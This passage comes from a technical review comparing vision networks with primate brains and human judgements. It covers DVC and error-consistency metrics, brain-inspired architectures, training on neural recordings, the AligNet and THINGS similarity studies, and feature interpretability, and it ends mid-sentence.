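More accurate networks had lower DVC with the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70 across the 43 networks). Many of the networks were variants of the same design and resembled each other more than they resembled the rest, so there were fewer than 43 independent results. Even so, nothing in the data suggests that accuracy brought the networks closer to the monkeys.

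The result for the adversarially trained networks is surprising because they controlled neurons much better than ordinary networks did. This is probably because controlling a neuron depends on how it responds to small, deliberate changes to a picture, whereas DVC depends on which ordinary pictures look like typical animals or boats. Adversarial training could improve the first without affecting the second. It did make the networks more like one another, with an average DVC of 0.69 between them.

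DVC has limits as evidence about behaviour. The monkeys only looked at the pictures, so Qian and colleagues calculated the ideal decision based on the recorded neurons. A monkey may not use its neurons that way. There were also only two monkeys, so only one comparison between them was possible.

Earlier studies of actual choices found that networks trained on more data behave more like people, which seems to conflict with the DVC results. Those studies measured error consistency, or how often two observers are right and wrong on the same images, compared with what chance would produce:

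$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{agree}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Suppose a person gets 90% of the images right and a network gets 60%. Even if the network fails on every image the person gets wrong, they can agree on at most 70% of the images. They would agree on 58% by chance, so $\kappa$ can't exceed 0.29. If the network improves to 90%, $\kappa$ can reach 1. A network can therefore seem to become more human-like partly because its accuracy approaches a person's.

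Qian and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed earlier data on outline drawings. Observers with very different accuracies had low error consistency, and a bias towards certain answers raised the agreement between networks. When they applied error consistency to the monkey recordings, using the same kind of classifier for every system, the results resembled those from DVC. Error consistency was 0.22 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.13 between networks and monkeys.

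The behaviour score in Gokce and Schrimpf's study is a different measure, but it also follows accuracy closely. Some of its steady rise may therefore reflect fewer mistakes overall rather than a more human-like way of choosing between objects.

### Where brains and models diverge

Mineault concludes in his November 2026 review that vision models and brains are not on course to converge. One of the gaps he describes is that networks predict only about half the variance in the responses of neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Scores have stayed at similar levels for ten years, and he sees no sign that larger and more varied training data will raise them.

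Another gap concerns geometry. The reverse-prediction experiments showed that networks have dimensions that researchers can't predict from the brain. Mineault adds that brains and networks may balance capacity against robustness differently. In V1, the variance of the $n$-th largest dimension falls roughly as $1/n$. If it fell more slowly, tiny changes in an image could cause abrupt changes in the response, but if it fell faster, the neurons could distinguish fewer images.

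Mineault is probably right that scaling up current training methods won't close the gap in prediction, since several studies using different data found the same plateau. But networks of this kind may still be able to match the brain better with a different training signal, because recognising objects in still photographs is only part of what people and monkeys use vision for. Mineault treats convergence as the default, and the places where it fails as clues to what is special about the brain.

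The brain data may also be part of the problem. Most benchmarks use recordings from animals or people passively viewing images. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compares passive recordings with recordings from two macaques that had to tell objects apart, and reports that the task's demands made networks match IT less well. A score from passive viewing may therefore miss some of the activity most closely connected with behaviour.

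### Adding parts of the brain's structure

VOneNet, which Joel Dapello and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the first stage of a convolutional network with a fixed simulation of V1, so only the later layers learn. The simulation combines Gabor filters with simple models of two types of V1 cell and adds random noise similar to that in real neurons. Networks with the simulated V1 classified corrupted and adversarially altered pictures more accurately than the same networks without it.

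People also cope well with corrupted pictures, but a network can do so without making the same mistakes as people. The benefit might also come from having any fixed, noisy filters at the front. VOneNet doesn't learn from brain recordings, so shuffled recordings can't serve as a control. A comparable control would keep the noise and number of filters but give the filters sizes and angles unlike those in V1.

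Later work has mostly studied how well these networks match the brain. Han and colleagues found that networks with this kind of first stage predicted V1 better than others. In Linsley and colleagues' first comparison, the match to IT stops improving at VOneGRCNN, a later version that adds recurrent connections. Gokce and Schrimpf suggest that such designs might reach higher brain scores with less computation.

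Lu and colleagues tested whether a cortex-like layout changes a network's behaviour. They built the All-Topographic Neural Network (All-TNN) with a topographic loss and without weight sharing.

People recognise objects more easily in the places where they usually see them. To measure this, Lu and colleagues showed 30 people cut-out pictures of 16 kinds of object. Each picture appeared for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing. They then mapped accuracy across positions for each kind of object. In the 2023 version of the study, the human maps correlated at 0.56 with how often the objects appear at each position in a large collection of photographs. The same correlation was 0.45 for the All-TNN's maps and 0.23 for those of a convolutional network with the same number of units.

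People's accuracy also depended more on position for objects that nearly always appear in the same place. The All-TNN had a similar tendency, but the convolutional network did not.

These figures compare each system with the photographs, not directly with people. Two maps that correlate with a third at 0.56 and 0.45 could correlate with each other anywhere from −0.49 to 0.99. But Lu and colleagues also report that the All-TNN agreed with human behaviour significantly better than the convolutional network did.

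Lu and colleagues attribute the All-TNN's human-like biases to its topography, but their comparison doesn't establish this, because the All-TNN differs from the convolutional network both in having a topographic loss and in lacking weight sharing. They trained a third network with neither the loss nor weight sharing, but in the 2023 version they left it out of the behavioural comparison because it had no meaningful map. That network could also learn different detectors for different places, so it might have shown the same biases. If so, the biases would come from dropping weight sharing, not from arranging similar units together. The loss could still contribute, since Truong and Hasson found that rewarding similar weights can change how networks respond to noise.

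The All-TNN's layout did affect how it used its units. Detectors near the centre of the picture were more varied than those at the edges, although nothing in the design favoured the centre. Removing half the units in the most varied regions reduced accuracy to 58% of its original level, compared with 91% for the most uniform regions. This resembles human vision, where more of V1 deals with the centre of gaze.

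Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, copied the direction of connections between brain areas. Their network has four visual areas, from V1 to IT, and three for hearing. Feedforward connections drive activity, while feedback connections only amplify it. In simplified form,

$$\text{activity} = \text{feedforward input} \times (1 + \max(0, \text{feedback})).$$

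Feedback can therefore strengthen a response but can't start one. Tugsbayar and colleagues used the layers of human cortex to estimate which areas come earlier in processing. In the resulting network, visual areas drive the hearing areas and receive feedback from them. For comparison, they built a version with these directions reversed, three with random directions, and one in which every connection between areas drives activity.

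They then gave the networks an ambiguous picture with a sound that didn't match it. The brain-based network's answers followed the picture from the start of training, while the other networks learned to do this later. Its bias towards the picture remained when its task was to recognise sounds. All versions learned to recognise clear pictures equally well, so the bias did not come from better vision in general. The version with only driving connections was about as accurate as a variant of the brain-based network in which feedback could also weakly drive activity, but its bias depended more on the task and the starting weights.

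The reversed and random versions serve as controls, as shuffled brain data does. The strong visual preference depended on the direction of the connections, not just on having feedback. But any network in which vision drives hearing might favour vision, even if the rest of its wiring were nothing like the brain's. Researchers also disagree about whether hearing comes later than vision in the human cortical hierarchy.

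The comparison with people is loose. Other experiments have found that people tend to favour vision, but Tugsbayar and colleagues did not give people the same pictures and sounds, or compare the network with brain recordings. The preference for vision was also a drawback when the networks had to switch between tasks, because the brain-based one was slower to learn to ignore misleading pictures. The editors of eLife judged the study's evidence to be solid overall, but found only partial support for a general framework that predicts behaviour.

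### Training on brain recordings

Adding brain recordings to a network's training is the most direct way to test whether a better match to the brain changes behaviour. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise objects while also making a late layer's representation more like recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT). The networks that matched IT better also agreed better with human behaviour and resisted adversarial changes better. The gains carried over to pictures in a different style, but not to kinds of object missing from the IT recordings.

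This result is stronger evidence of a causal link than a comparison of ready-made networks, because the researchers deliberately changed how closely the networks matched IT. The failure on new kinds of object suggests that the networks learned something about particular objects rather than a generally more human way of seeing. Extra training on pictures of those objects could also have helped, regardless of what the neural data contributed.

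A shuffled control can separate these explanations. It uses the same pictures and recordings but pairs each picture with the response to a different one. If the network improves just as much with the shuffled pairs, the gain can't come from information in the recordings about the pictures.

Gokce and colleagues used this control in 2026. They fitted a regression from a network to the brain data and froze the regression. Then they adjusted the network to improve the predictions while continuing to train it on ImageNet. In a small vision transformer, the average brain score rose from 0.529 to 0.535. The gain was largest on the data set used for training, at about 0.011, but scores also rose by about 0.005 on data from other recording methods. Shuffling the pairs lowered the scores, even on data sets not used in training. The correct pairing therefore mattered, although the benefit was very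 small.

*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reached a similar result with fMRI recordings of people watching the television series *Friends*. Training a small set of added weights improved predictions by 0.036. As a control, the researchers shifted the brain responses in time, so that they kept their normal structure but no longer matched what was on the screen. Training on these shifted responses made predictions 0.073 worse than leaving the added weights untrained. Each version was run only once, but predictions worsened in 996 of 1,000 brain regions.

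A shuffled control is easy to beat, because training on responses paired with the wrong pictures can damage a network. Beating it shows that the information about the pictures matters, but not that the information has to come from a brain. Responses from another good vision network to the same pictures might work equally well. To test this, researchers could make synthetic brain data from such a network, with as much noise as the real recordings, and compare the gains from training on each.

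The two 2026 experiments measured how well networks predict the brain, not how they behave. Behaviour may not have improved with the brain scores, because in Gokce and colleagues' study accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3% to 76.9% as the brain score rose, and in the earlier scaling study more accurate networks made more human-like confusions. Researchers still need to train networks on correct, shuffled and synthetic brain data, match them for accuracy, and compare their errors with people's on new kinds of object.

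Linsley and colleagues describe a method called harmonization that starts from human behaviour instead. Researchers train a network to recognise objects while rewarding it for relying on the parts of the picture that people marked in ClickMe. The resulting networks were more like people in their object choices and their sensitivity to adversarial changes. The networks also predicted IT significantly better, even though they were not trained on brain recordings.

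## Does matching human similarity judgements make a model agree with people more widely?

Models trained on people's judgements of which objects are alike also agree better with other people's judgements of other sets of pictures. The benefit is smaller for fine visual distinctions, and there is little evidence that this training leads models to make the same mistakes as people or rely on the same parts of a picture. Researchers call all of these "human alignment", so readers can easily mistake a high score on one for evidence about the others.

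### Which of three pictures is the odd one out?

Much of the evidence comes from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. People see three of the objects at a time and choose the one that differs most from the other two. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that there is no correct choice and that people often disagree. The data set contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, covering less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets.

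A model needs no instructions to take the same test. Researchers record its activity for each picture and compute the similarity of each pair. The picture left out of the most similar pair counts as the model's choice. Suppose a model gives these similarities for a cat, a dog and a candelabra:

| Pair | Similarity $S$ | $e^S$ | Odd one out if this pair is closest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
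| Cat and dog | 3 | 20.1 | Candelabra | 84% |
| Cat and candelabra | 1 | 2.7 | Dog | 11% |
| Dog and candelabra | 0 | 1.0 | Cat | 4% |

The cat and dog are the most similar pair, so the model's odd one out is the candelabra. The last column divides each $e^S$ by the total, 23.8, to give a probability. Researchers use these probabilities to train models, but the usual score, odd-one-out accuracy, is just the share of triplets for which the model's first choice matches a person's. Random guessing would score 33%, because each triplet has three pictures.

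No model can score 100%. To find the highest possible score, the THINGS team collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives the resulting maximum as 67.2%, so a model that scores 50% is about halfway between guessing and the best possible result.

The THINGS triplets are random, so the three objects usually have little in common. People then rely mostly on broad categories, such as animals or vehicles, according to *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023). Two other data sets test finer distinctions:

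- **Levels**, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, has three types of triplet. Coarse triplets show three different categories, fine triplets show three pictures from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another.
- **NIGHTS** has about 20,000 triplets of computer-generated pictures. Each consists of a reference picture and two variations, which usually show the same kind of thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or number of objects. People choose the variation that looks more like the reference, so guessing gives 50%.

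### Which models agree with people?

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues tested a wide range of existing models on THINGS. A model's accuracy on ImageNet was barely correlated (0.099) with how well it predicted people's choices. The number of parameters made no difference, and neither did the architecture when the training objective stayed the same. But ResNet-50 models trained with different objectives scored very differently. Among self-supervised networks, those trained to tell different photographs apart agreed with people better than those trained only to match altered copies of one photograph, although the second group was more accurate on ImageNet.

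Models trained on captioned pictures, or on very large and varied collections, generally agreed with people better than models trained on ImageNet alone. Conwell and colleagues found a similar pattern for brain activity, where the choice of training images also mattered much more than the architecture.

More data of the same kind may not close the remaining gap. The models trained on captioned pictures used between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, but they all scored between 60% and 61.5% after researchers adjusted their representations to fit people's choices. A model fitted directly to the human choices, which can't process new pictures, reached 64%.

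Results also varied widely between kinds of object, which the averages don't show. Most models captured similarities among animals and foods fairly well, but many did badly on sports equipment and on objects associated with royalty. The models trained on captioned pictures did well overall, but before adjustment they were among the worst on vehicles.

### Different reasons for the same choice

A model can choose the same odd one out as a person for a different reason, and odd-one-out accuracy doesn't measure that difference. Given a strawberry, a cherry and a blue bicycle, people would probably pick the bicycle because the other two are fruit, while a network might pick it because the other two are small and red.

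Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the properties that could explain the choices. They computed the choices of VGG-16, an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet, for 20 million triplets. Then they gave every picture a score on each of a set of dimensions, with most scores zero and none negative, and adjusted the scores until these predicted the network's choices. They did the same for people's choices, and ended up with 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

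Two experts rated each dimension as mainly visual, mainly about meaning, mixed, or unclear. Dimensions about meaning, such as being food or technology, clearly dominated for people. In the network, visual dimensions, such as roundness or greenness, had much more weight, as did mixed ones. Four other networks showed the same bias. Two is a small number of raters, but a separate check based on text gave a similar result.

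Many of the network's dimensions looked easy to interpret. When Mahner and colleagues generated pictures to score highly on a dimension, the pictures usually fitted the label people had given it. But a direct comparison with the human dimensions showed that the network's dimensions only approximated them and did not follow a single property as consistently as their labels suggested.

If a network has the right properties but gives them the wrong weight, a simple adjustment can improve its agreement with people. Suppose it represents pictures by how fruit-like and how red they are:

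| | Fruit | Red | Fruit × 3 | Red × 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Lemon | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The similarity of two pictures is the product of their scores on each property, summed across all properties. The original similarity is 4 for the strawberry and fire engine and 1 for the strawberry and lemon, so the lemon is the odd one out. The adjustment changes these similarities to 1 and 9, which makes the fire engine the odd one out, although the network has learned nothing new about fruit or colour.

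Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues fitted adjustments of this general kind, called linear transformations, to part of the THINGS data. The adjusted models agreed better with people on THINGS pictures that weren't used in the fitting. They also agreed better with two other groups of 20 people, who had placed similar pictures close together on a screen, so the improvement wasn't specific to the odd-one-out task.

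### Training on human-like similarity

A linear transformation reweights a model's final representation but leaves the rest of the model as it was. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues went further and retrained whole models with a method called AligNet. Since 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 pictures are too narrow a basis for this, they used a second model to imitate people:

1. They took SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained on captioned pictures, and fitted a linear transformation to the THINGS choices. This raised its accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%.
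2. They used this "teacher" to sort the ImageNet training pictures into clusters.
3. They sampled ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probability for each possible choice.
4. They trained other models, the "students", to give the same probabilities.

In simplified form, the students minimised

$$\text{average over triplets of } \sum_{\text{pairs}} p \log \frac{p}{q} \; + \; \lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2,$$

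where $p$ is the teacher's probability that a pair is the most similar of the three, and $q$ is the student's. The first term is zero when the two agree. If the teacher is split 60 to 40 between two answers, a student that is certain of the first answer pays a penalty, so the students learn how doubtful a choice is as well as which choice is likeliest. The second term keeps the student's weights $\theta$ close to their starting values $\theta_0$, to preserve what it already knew.

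The students were seven vision transformers with different sizes and kinds of training. On THINGS their accuracy rose from between 35% and 51% to between 59% and 63%. An earlier version of the paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), gives the results for each model on Levels, where 473 people supplied new judgements:

| Type of triplet | Agreement among people | Models before training | Models after training |
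|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 62% | 35–57% | 66–69% |
| Fine | 66% | 41–63% | 59–63% |
| Class boundary | 89% | 70–94% | 93–94% |

ViT-L, the largest ordinary classifier, scored 94% on class-boundary triplets before AligNet training but only 35% on coarse ones, barely better than guessing. Training on labels might be expected to produce this gap, because the usual loss penalises a network for confusing a lizard with anything else but doesn't require lizards to be closer to frogs than to fruit. In ViT-B, the medium-sized classifier, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After AligNet training, they lay closer to other animals.

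The trained models' coarse scores are higher than the agreement among people, but the two figures are calculated differently, so this doesn't mean the models understand people better than people do. Five participants saw each triplet, and a model gets full credit for matching the majority. If four chose the lizard and one chose the lemon, a model that chose the lizard scores 100%. To measure agreement among people, the researchers compared each person's choice with the majority of the other four. The four who chose the lizard match, but the fifth doesn't, so the human figure for the same triplet is 80%.

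The models' uncertainty also became more human-like. People take longer on triplets they disagree about, so response time is a rough measure of their uncertainty. Before training, the models' uncertainty about coarse triplets barely correlated with people's response times (−0.01 to 0.18). After training, the correlations were about 0.5.

The pictures in Levels and those used for training both came from ImageNet, so Levels tests new judgements more than unfamiliar kinds of picture. On older data sets, the gains were again largest for broad categories. ViT-B's correlation with people's ratings of varied objects rose from 0.09 to 0.70. For pictures within one category, such as different animals, it rose from 0.23 to 0.45, while DINOv1, which learned without labels, stayed at about 0.47.

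With written instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55% and 61% on the coarse triplets in the Levels test, well below the AligNet models. More capable Gemini models have since replaced both and may do better.

The 2024 version also compares networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on Ecoset, whose categories reflect the objects that matter in everyday life. Each group was more human-like on Levels in six of the twelve comparisons. The paper nevertheless reports that the Ecoset networks were less human-like in most settings, and so questions whether more natural training pictures help. ImageNet's clearest advantage was on class-boundary triplets, which use ImageNet's own pictures and categories.

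### How much of the gain comes from people?

AligNet students learn from a large model as well as from human judgements, and the large model could help them by itself. The researchers therefore trained a second set of students on the teacher as it was before the adjustment to THINGS. The odd-one-out accuracies for two of the models separate the two influences:

| Test | Model | Before training | Copying the original teacher | Copying the human-adjusted teacher |
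|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | ViT-B | 35% | 47% | 60% |
| THINGS | DINOv2 | 51% | 49% | 62% |
| Levels, coarse | ViT-B | 36% | 56% | 68% |
| Levels, coarse | DINOv2 | 57% | 49% | 69% |
| Levels, fine | ViT-B | 46% | 57% | 60% |
| Levels, fine | DINOv2 | 58% | 55% | 62% |

For ViT-B, copying the original teacher produced about half the gain on THINGS and nearly four-fifths of the gain on fine triplets. DINOv2, which was trained on a larger set of unlabelled images, became less human-like when it copied the original teacher, so its whole improvement depended on the human judgements. The human data clearly helped, but it accounts for only part of the before-and-after gains in weaker models.

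AligNet training also improved performance on ordinary tasks. With one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set. The models also did better when the test pictures showed different varieties from the training pictures, such as poodles after training on Dalmatians. The human adjustment probably contributed here, because SigLIP-So400m improved even when it learned from its own adjusted judgements rather than from a stronger model's. Results on corrupted pictures and drawings were mixed, with slight losses in the SigLIP models.

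The one-example results fit one side of the U-shaped relation reported in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, where very human-like models learn well from few examples. The results don't show whether a smaller shift towards human judgements would have made the models worse, as the U shape suggests it might.

### Fine similarity helps with different tasks

Training on NIGHTS improves models at some tasks and makes them worse at others. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) summarises experiments in which models tuned on human judgements of this kind outperformed the originals at counting objects, finding a particular item in a collection, and marking out the objects in a picture. Counting errors fell in 35 of 36 comparisons, and depth estimates improved in 27 of 36. But the tuned models generally became worse at classifying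 ordinary photographs.

The content of NIGHTS may explain both results. The images within a triplet often differ in the number or position of objects, so a model that learns to predict people's choices must represent both. But two birds of different species can look more alike than two birds of the same species in different poses. Training that pulls the first pair together makes it harder to tell the species apart.

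When the same researchers used an equal number of THINGS triplets instead, performance on counting and finding items got worse. The effect therefore depends on which human similarity judgements are used. Training on judgements about broad categories makes a model insensitive to differences in pose and number, while training on NIGHTS makes it sensitive to them. With more training on NIGHTS, the benefit for finding items peaked early and then shrank.

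The losses may be avoidable. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* describes gLocal, a linear transformation fitted to human judgements that changes the relations between broad groups while keeping each picture's close neighbours. Simpler transformations made models worse at other tasks, but gLocal left their performance about the same or slightly better. AligNet's penalty on weight changes has a similar purpose.

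In *Beginning With You*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used NIGHTS to set a model's starting weights before training it on captioned pictures. This improved its performance across 29 classification tests, whereas tuning on NIGHTS after training tended to harm classification. Training on captioned pictures afterwards may have kept the useful part of the human judgements and undone the rest, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

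### Mistakes and attended regions

Two other common measures of human-likeness don't use similarity judgements. One is error consistency, which measures how much a model and a person agree, beyond chance, on which images are hard. Suppose each gets 90 of 100 images right. If they get the same ten wrong, error consistency is 1. If they have no errors in common, they agree on 80 images, slightly fewer than the 82 expected by chance, so error consistency is −0.11. Two models with equal accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how human their mistakes are.

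The other measure is the overlap between the regions a model relies on and those people mark as important, as in the ClickMe comparison. Suppose a person ranks the parts of a photograph from most to least important as hull, sail, water and sky, while a network ranks them water, sky, hull and sail. Both may answer "boat", but the correlation between their rankings is −0.6. Harmonization, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2022, improves this overlap without reducing accuracy. Harmonized networks also make more human-like object choices, which is evidence that training on the regions people attend to has a wider benefit, but these networks were not trained on similarity judgements.

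If all these measures tracked one underlying likeness to people, they should change together as models improve. They don't:

| Measure | What the model and people agree about | Trend as models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS | Which objects are alike | Almost unrelated to ImageNet accuracy |
| Judgements of distorted pictures | How different a picture looks after distortion | Falls with larger size and longer training |
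| Error consistency | Which images are hard | Rises with larger training sets |
| Overlap of attended regions | Which parts of a picture matter | Falls among the more accurate networks |

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) is the source for the second row. It also found lower agreement with stronger data augmentation and regularisation, two standard ways of improving accuracy. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues summarise the earlier research on error consistency. The last row is Linsley and colleagues' ClickMe result. Each trend comes from a different set of models, so the table can't show how any one model would rank on all four measures.

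Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, scored the same six vision transformers on how well they matched people on attended regions, coarse similarity and fine similarity. They compared each score with how well people could predict where a model's features respond. The correlation was 0.84 for coarse similarity (measured on THINGS), −0.41 for fine similarity (measured on NIGHTS) and 0.14 for attended regions. Given the first two figures, the THINGS and NIGHTS scores can't correlate with each other at more than 0.15, so a model's rank on THINGS was a poor guide to its rank on NIGHTS. By the same calculation, the correlation between THINGS and attended regions could be anywhere from −0.42 to 0.65, so it remains unclear how those two scores are related.

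Models that agree more with people on coarse similarity judgements sometimes also agree more on fine ones. Before training, the seven students and the teacher in the AligNet study ranked almost the same on coarse and fine triplets, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Their ranking on class-boundary triplets was quite different, with a correlation of −0.24 with the coarse ranking. Fine triplets in Levels and NIGHTS may measure different things, because a fine triplet in Levels shows three separate photographs from one category, while the pictures in NIGHTS are variations on one another.

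The mismatch may be greatest for the simplest visual properties. *MAME*, a study of model metamers, found that a network and people agreed fairly well about high-level features but not about low-level ones. This may be because the first filters in ResNet-50 cover only 7 × 7 pixels and miss gradual changes in brightness across a picture. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that filtering out fine detail makes models behave more like people, which fits this explanation.

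A model's rank can also depend on which layer researchers test. Later layers usually agree with people best on odd-one-out choices, but the middle layers of small networks agree best on distorted pictures. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that agreement was highest in the final layer of every convolutional network tested, but in the middle layers of transformers trained on captioned pictures. Testing only final layers would make those transformers seem less human-like than they are.

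Training on similarity judgements could still have a wider effect. AligNet's robustness tests count correct answers, and a model can get more right without its remaining mistakes becoming more like people's. Researchers could check for a wider effect by measuring error consistency and attended regions in the same models before and after AligNet training, with copies of the original teacher as a control.

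### Whose judgements?

These comparisons usually use people's average or majority judgement. For Levels, the researchers used the website Prolific to recruit fluent English speakers aged 18 to 50 with normal colour vision, whose average age was 32. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues acknowledge that similarity judgements may differ systematically between individuals and cultures, and a sample like this can't show how much.

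Filtering removes some disagreement among people before models are compared with them. The Levels team included 16 easy triplets on which everyone in a pilot study had agreed, and excluded 19 participants who gave the expected answer on fewer than 90% of them. This is a sensible way to remove people who aren't paying attention, but it could also remove a few with unusual ideas of similarity. NIGHTS keeps only triplets on which all of its six to ten raters agreed, so a high score shows agreement with people only on cases where people agree with one another.

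Even the best possible set of answers to the THINGS triplets would conflict with about a third of people's choices. Some of this disagreement is probably inconsistency, since the same person might answer differently on another day. But some people may consistently use a different rule from others. Suppose three in five people group objects by what they are and two in five by colour. On triplets where the rules conflict, a model that always follows the majority would get a perfect score when scored against the majority choice, but it would disagree with two-fifths of people every time.

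AligNet's probabilities deal with only part of this problem. They can represent a 60 to 40 split, but not whether it arises because everyone is unsure or because two groups are each certain of a different answer. THINGS can't distinguish these cases for most triplets because it has only one answer for each. To do so, researchers would need the same people to judge the same triplets more than once. They could then compare a model with each person and check whether it differs from people more than people differ from one another.

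## Which kinds of likeness go with features people can understand?

The most direct evidence comes from a study in which Colin and colleagues asked people to locate and describe features of six vision transformers. People understood features best in models that matched human judgments of broad similarities between objects, and in models whose features responded to small parts of a picture. Matching human judgments of fine similarities, or of which parts of a picture matter, had no clear link with understanding. The researchers did not test likeness to brain recordings or to the layout of cortex. Neuroscientists have separately asked whether models that predict the brain accurately also help to explain it.

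### An earlier test and its flaw

In 2023, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine vision models, using 80 units from each. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it strongly. The researchers concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret.

People can pass this test without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating pictures all show corn and one of the new pictures does too, the other must be the answer. To measure the effect of such shortcuts, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no clue to what it responds to. Participants should have scored 50% by guessing, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

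In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead, with about 27 points to ResNet-50's 23. But ResNet-50 had a higher baseline, so it had less room to improve. As a share of the possible improvement, the two scores are almost equal, at about 57%.

### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin and colleagues removed the choice between two pictures and tested sparse autoencoder features instead of single units, because single units often respond to several unrelated things. Their autoencoders had 3,840 features for the smallest model and 7,680 for each of the others, with 38 active at a time. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they selected the three features that contributed most to each model's classification.

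Participants saw three clues to a feature: nine photographs that activated it strongly, heatmaps of where it responded in them, and a synthetic picture designed to activate it. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of a picture and records how the response changes. Each participant then did one of two tasks:

- **Pointing.** They clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond.
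- **Describing.** They wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

The researchers scored each click against the new photograph's heatmap. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with lower values than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with values below the heatmap's average. The score is

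$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A click on a pixel of average value therefore scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. If a feature responds only in a small area, so that 80% of pixels are below average, a click with $p = 0.9$ scores 0.75. The same $p$ would score 0.9 if the feature were more spread out, with half the pixels below average.

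However, purely random clicks score $0.75 - 0.5p_\mu$ on average, which is 0.35 for the compact feature and 0.5 for the spread-out one. Because the rule gives random guesses lower scores on compact features, it can't explain why models with compact features scored higher.

A more serious concern is that people who don't understand a feature may click on the main object. They would often be right, because features that matter for classification tend to lie on the object. A control with uninformative clues, like the one that exposed the flaw in the older test, would measure how much this habit raises scores.

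The descriptions received two scores. The first, plausibility, uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to measure how well a description matches the parts of the nine photographs where the feature responds. The second, agreement, measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

### The older classifiers did best

Two of the six models, ViT-S and ViT-B, are supervised, meaning they learned from labelled pictures. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses.

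| Model | Training | Click score | Click score with a second heatmap method | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
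| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B is the same size as the four foundation models but beat them all on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Its lead on clicks, which are scored out of 100, depends partly on the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with another method, HSIC, ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below CLIP and DINOv3. The descriptions are better evidence that supervised models are easier to interpret, since both supervised models led on both description scores.

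People were most confident about DINOv2, though they located and described its features least consistently. A researcher who judged interpretability by how clear the features seemed would have ranked DINOv2 as the most interpretable.

### What went with understanding

Colin and colleagues then compared the three scores with nine properties of the models. Values in bold are significant at the 0.05 level.

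| Property | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at labelling every region of a picture | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Accuracy at grouping regions into objects | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Image locality | **0.91** | **0.99** | **0.82** |
| Match to the regions people attend to | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Fine similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
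| Fine similarity (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Coarse similarity (THINGS) | **0.84** | **0.85** | **0.85** |
| Coarse similarity (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Image locality is how far a feature's response is confined to a small part of the picture. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels, the researchers measured it as

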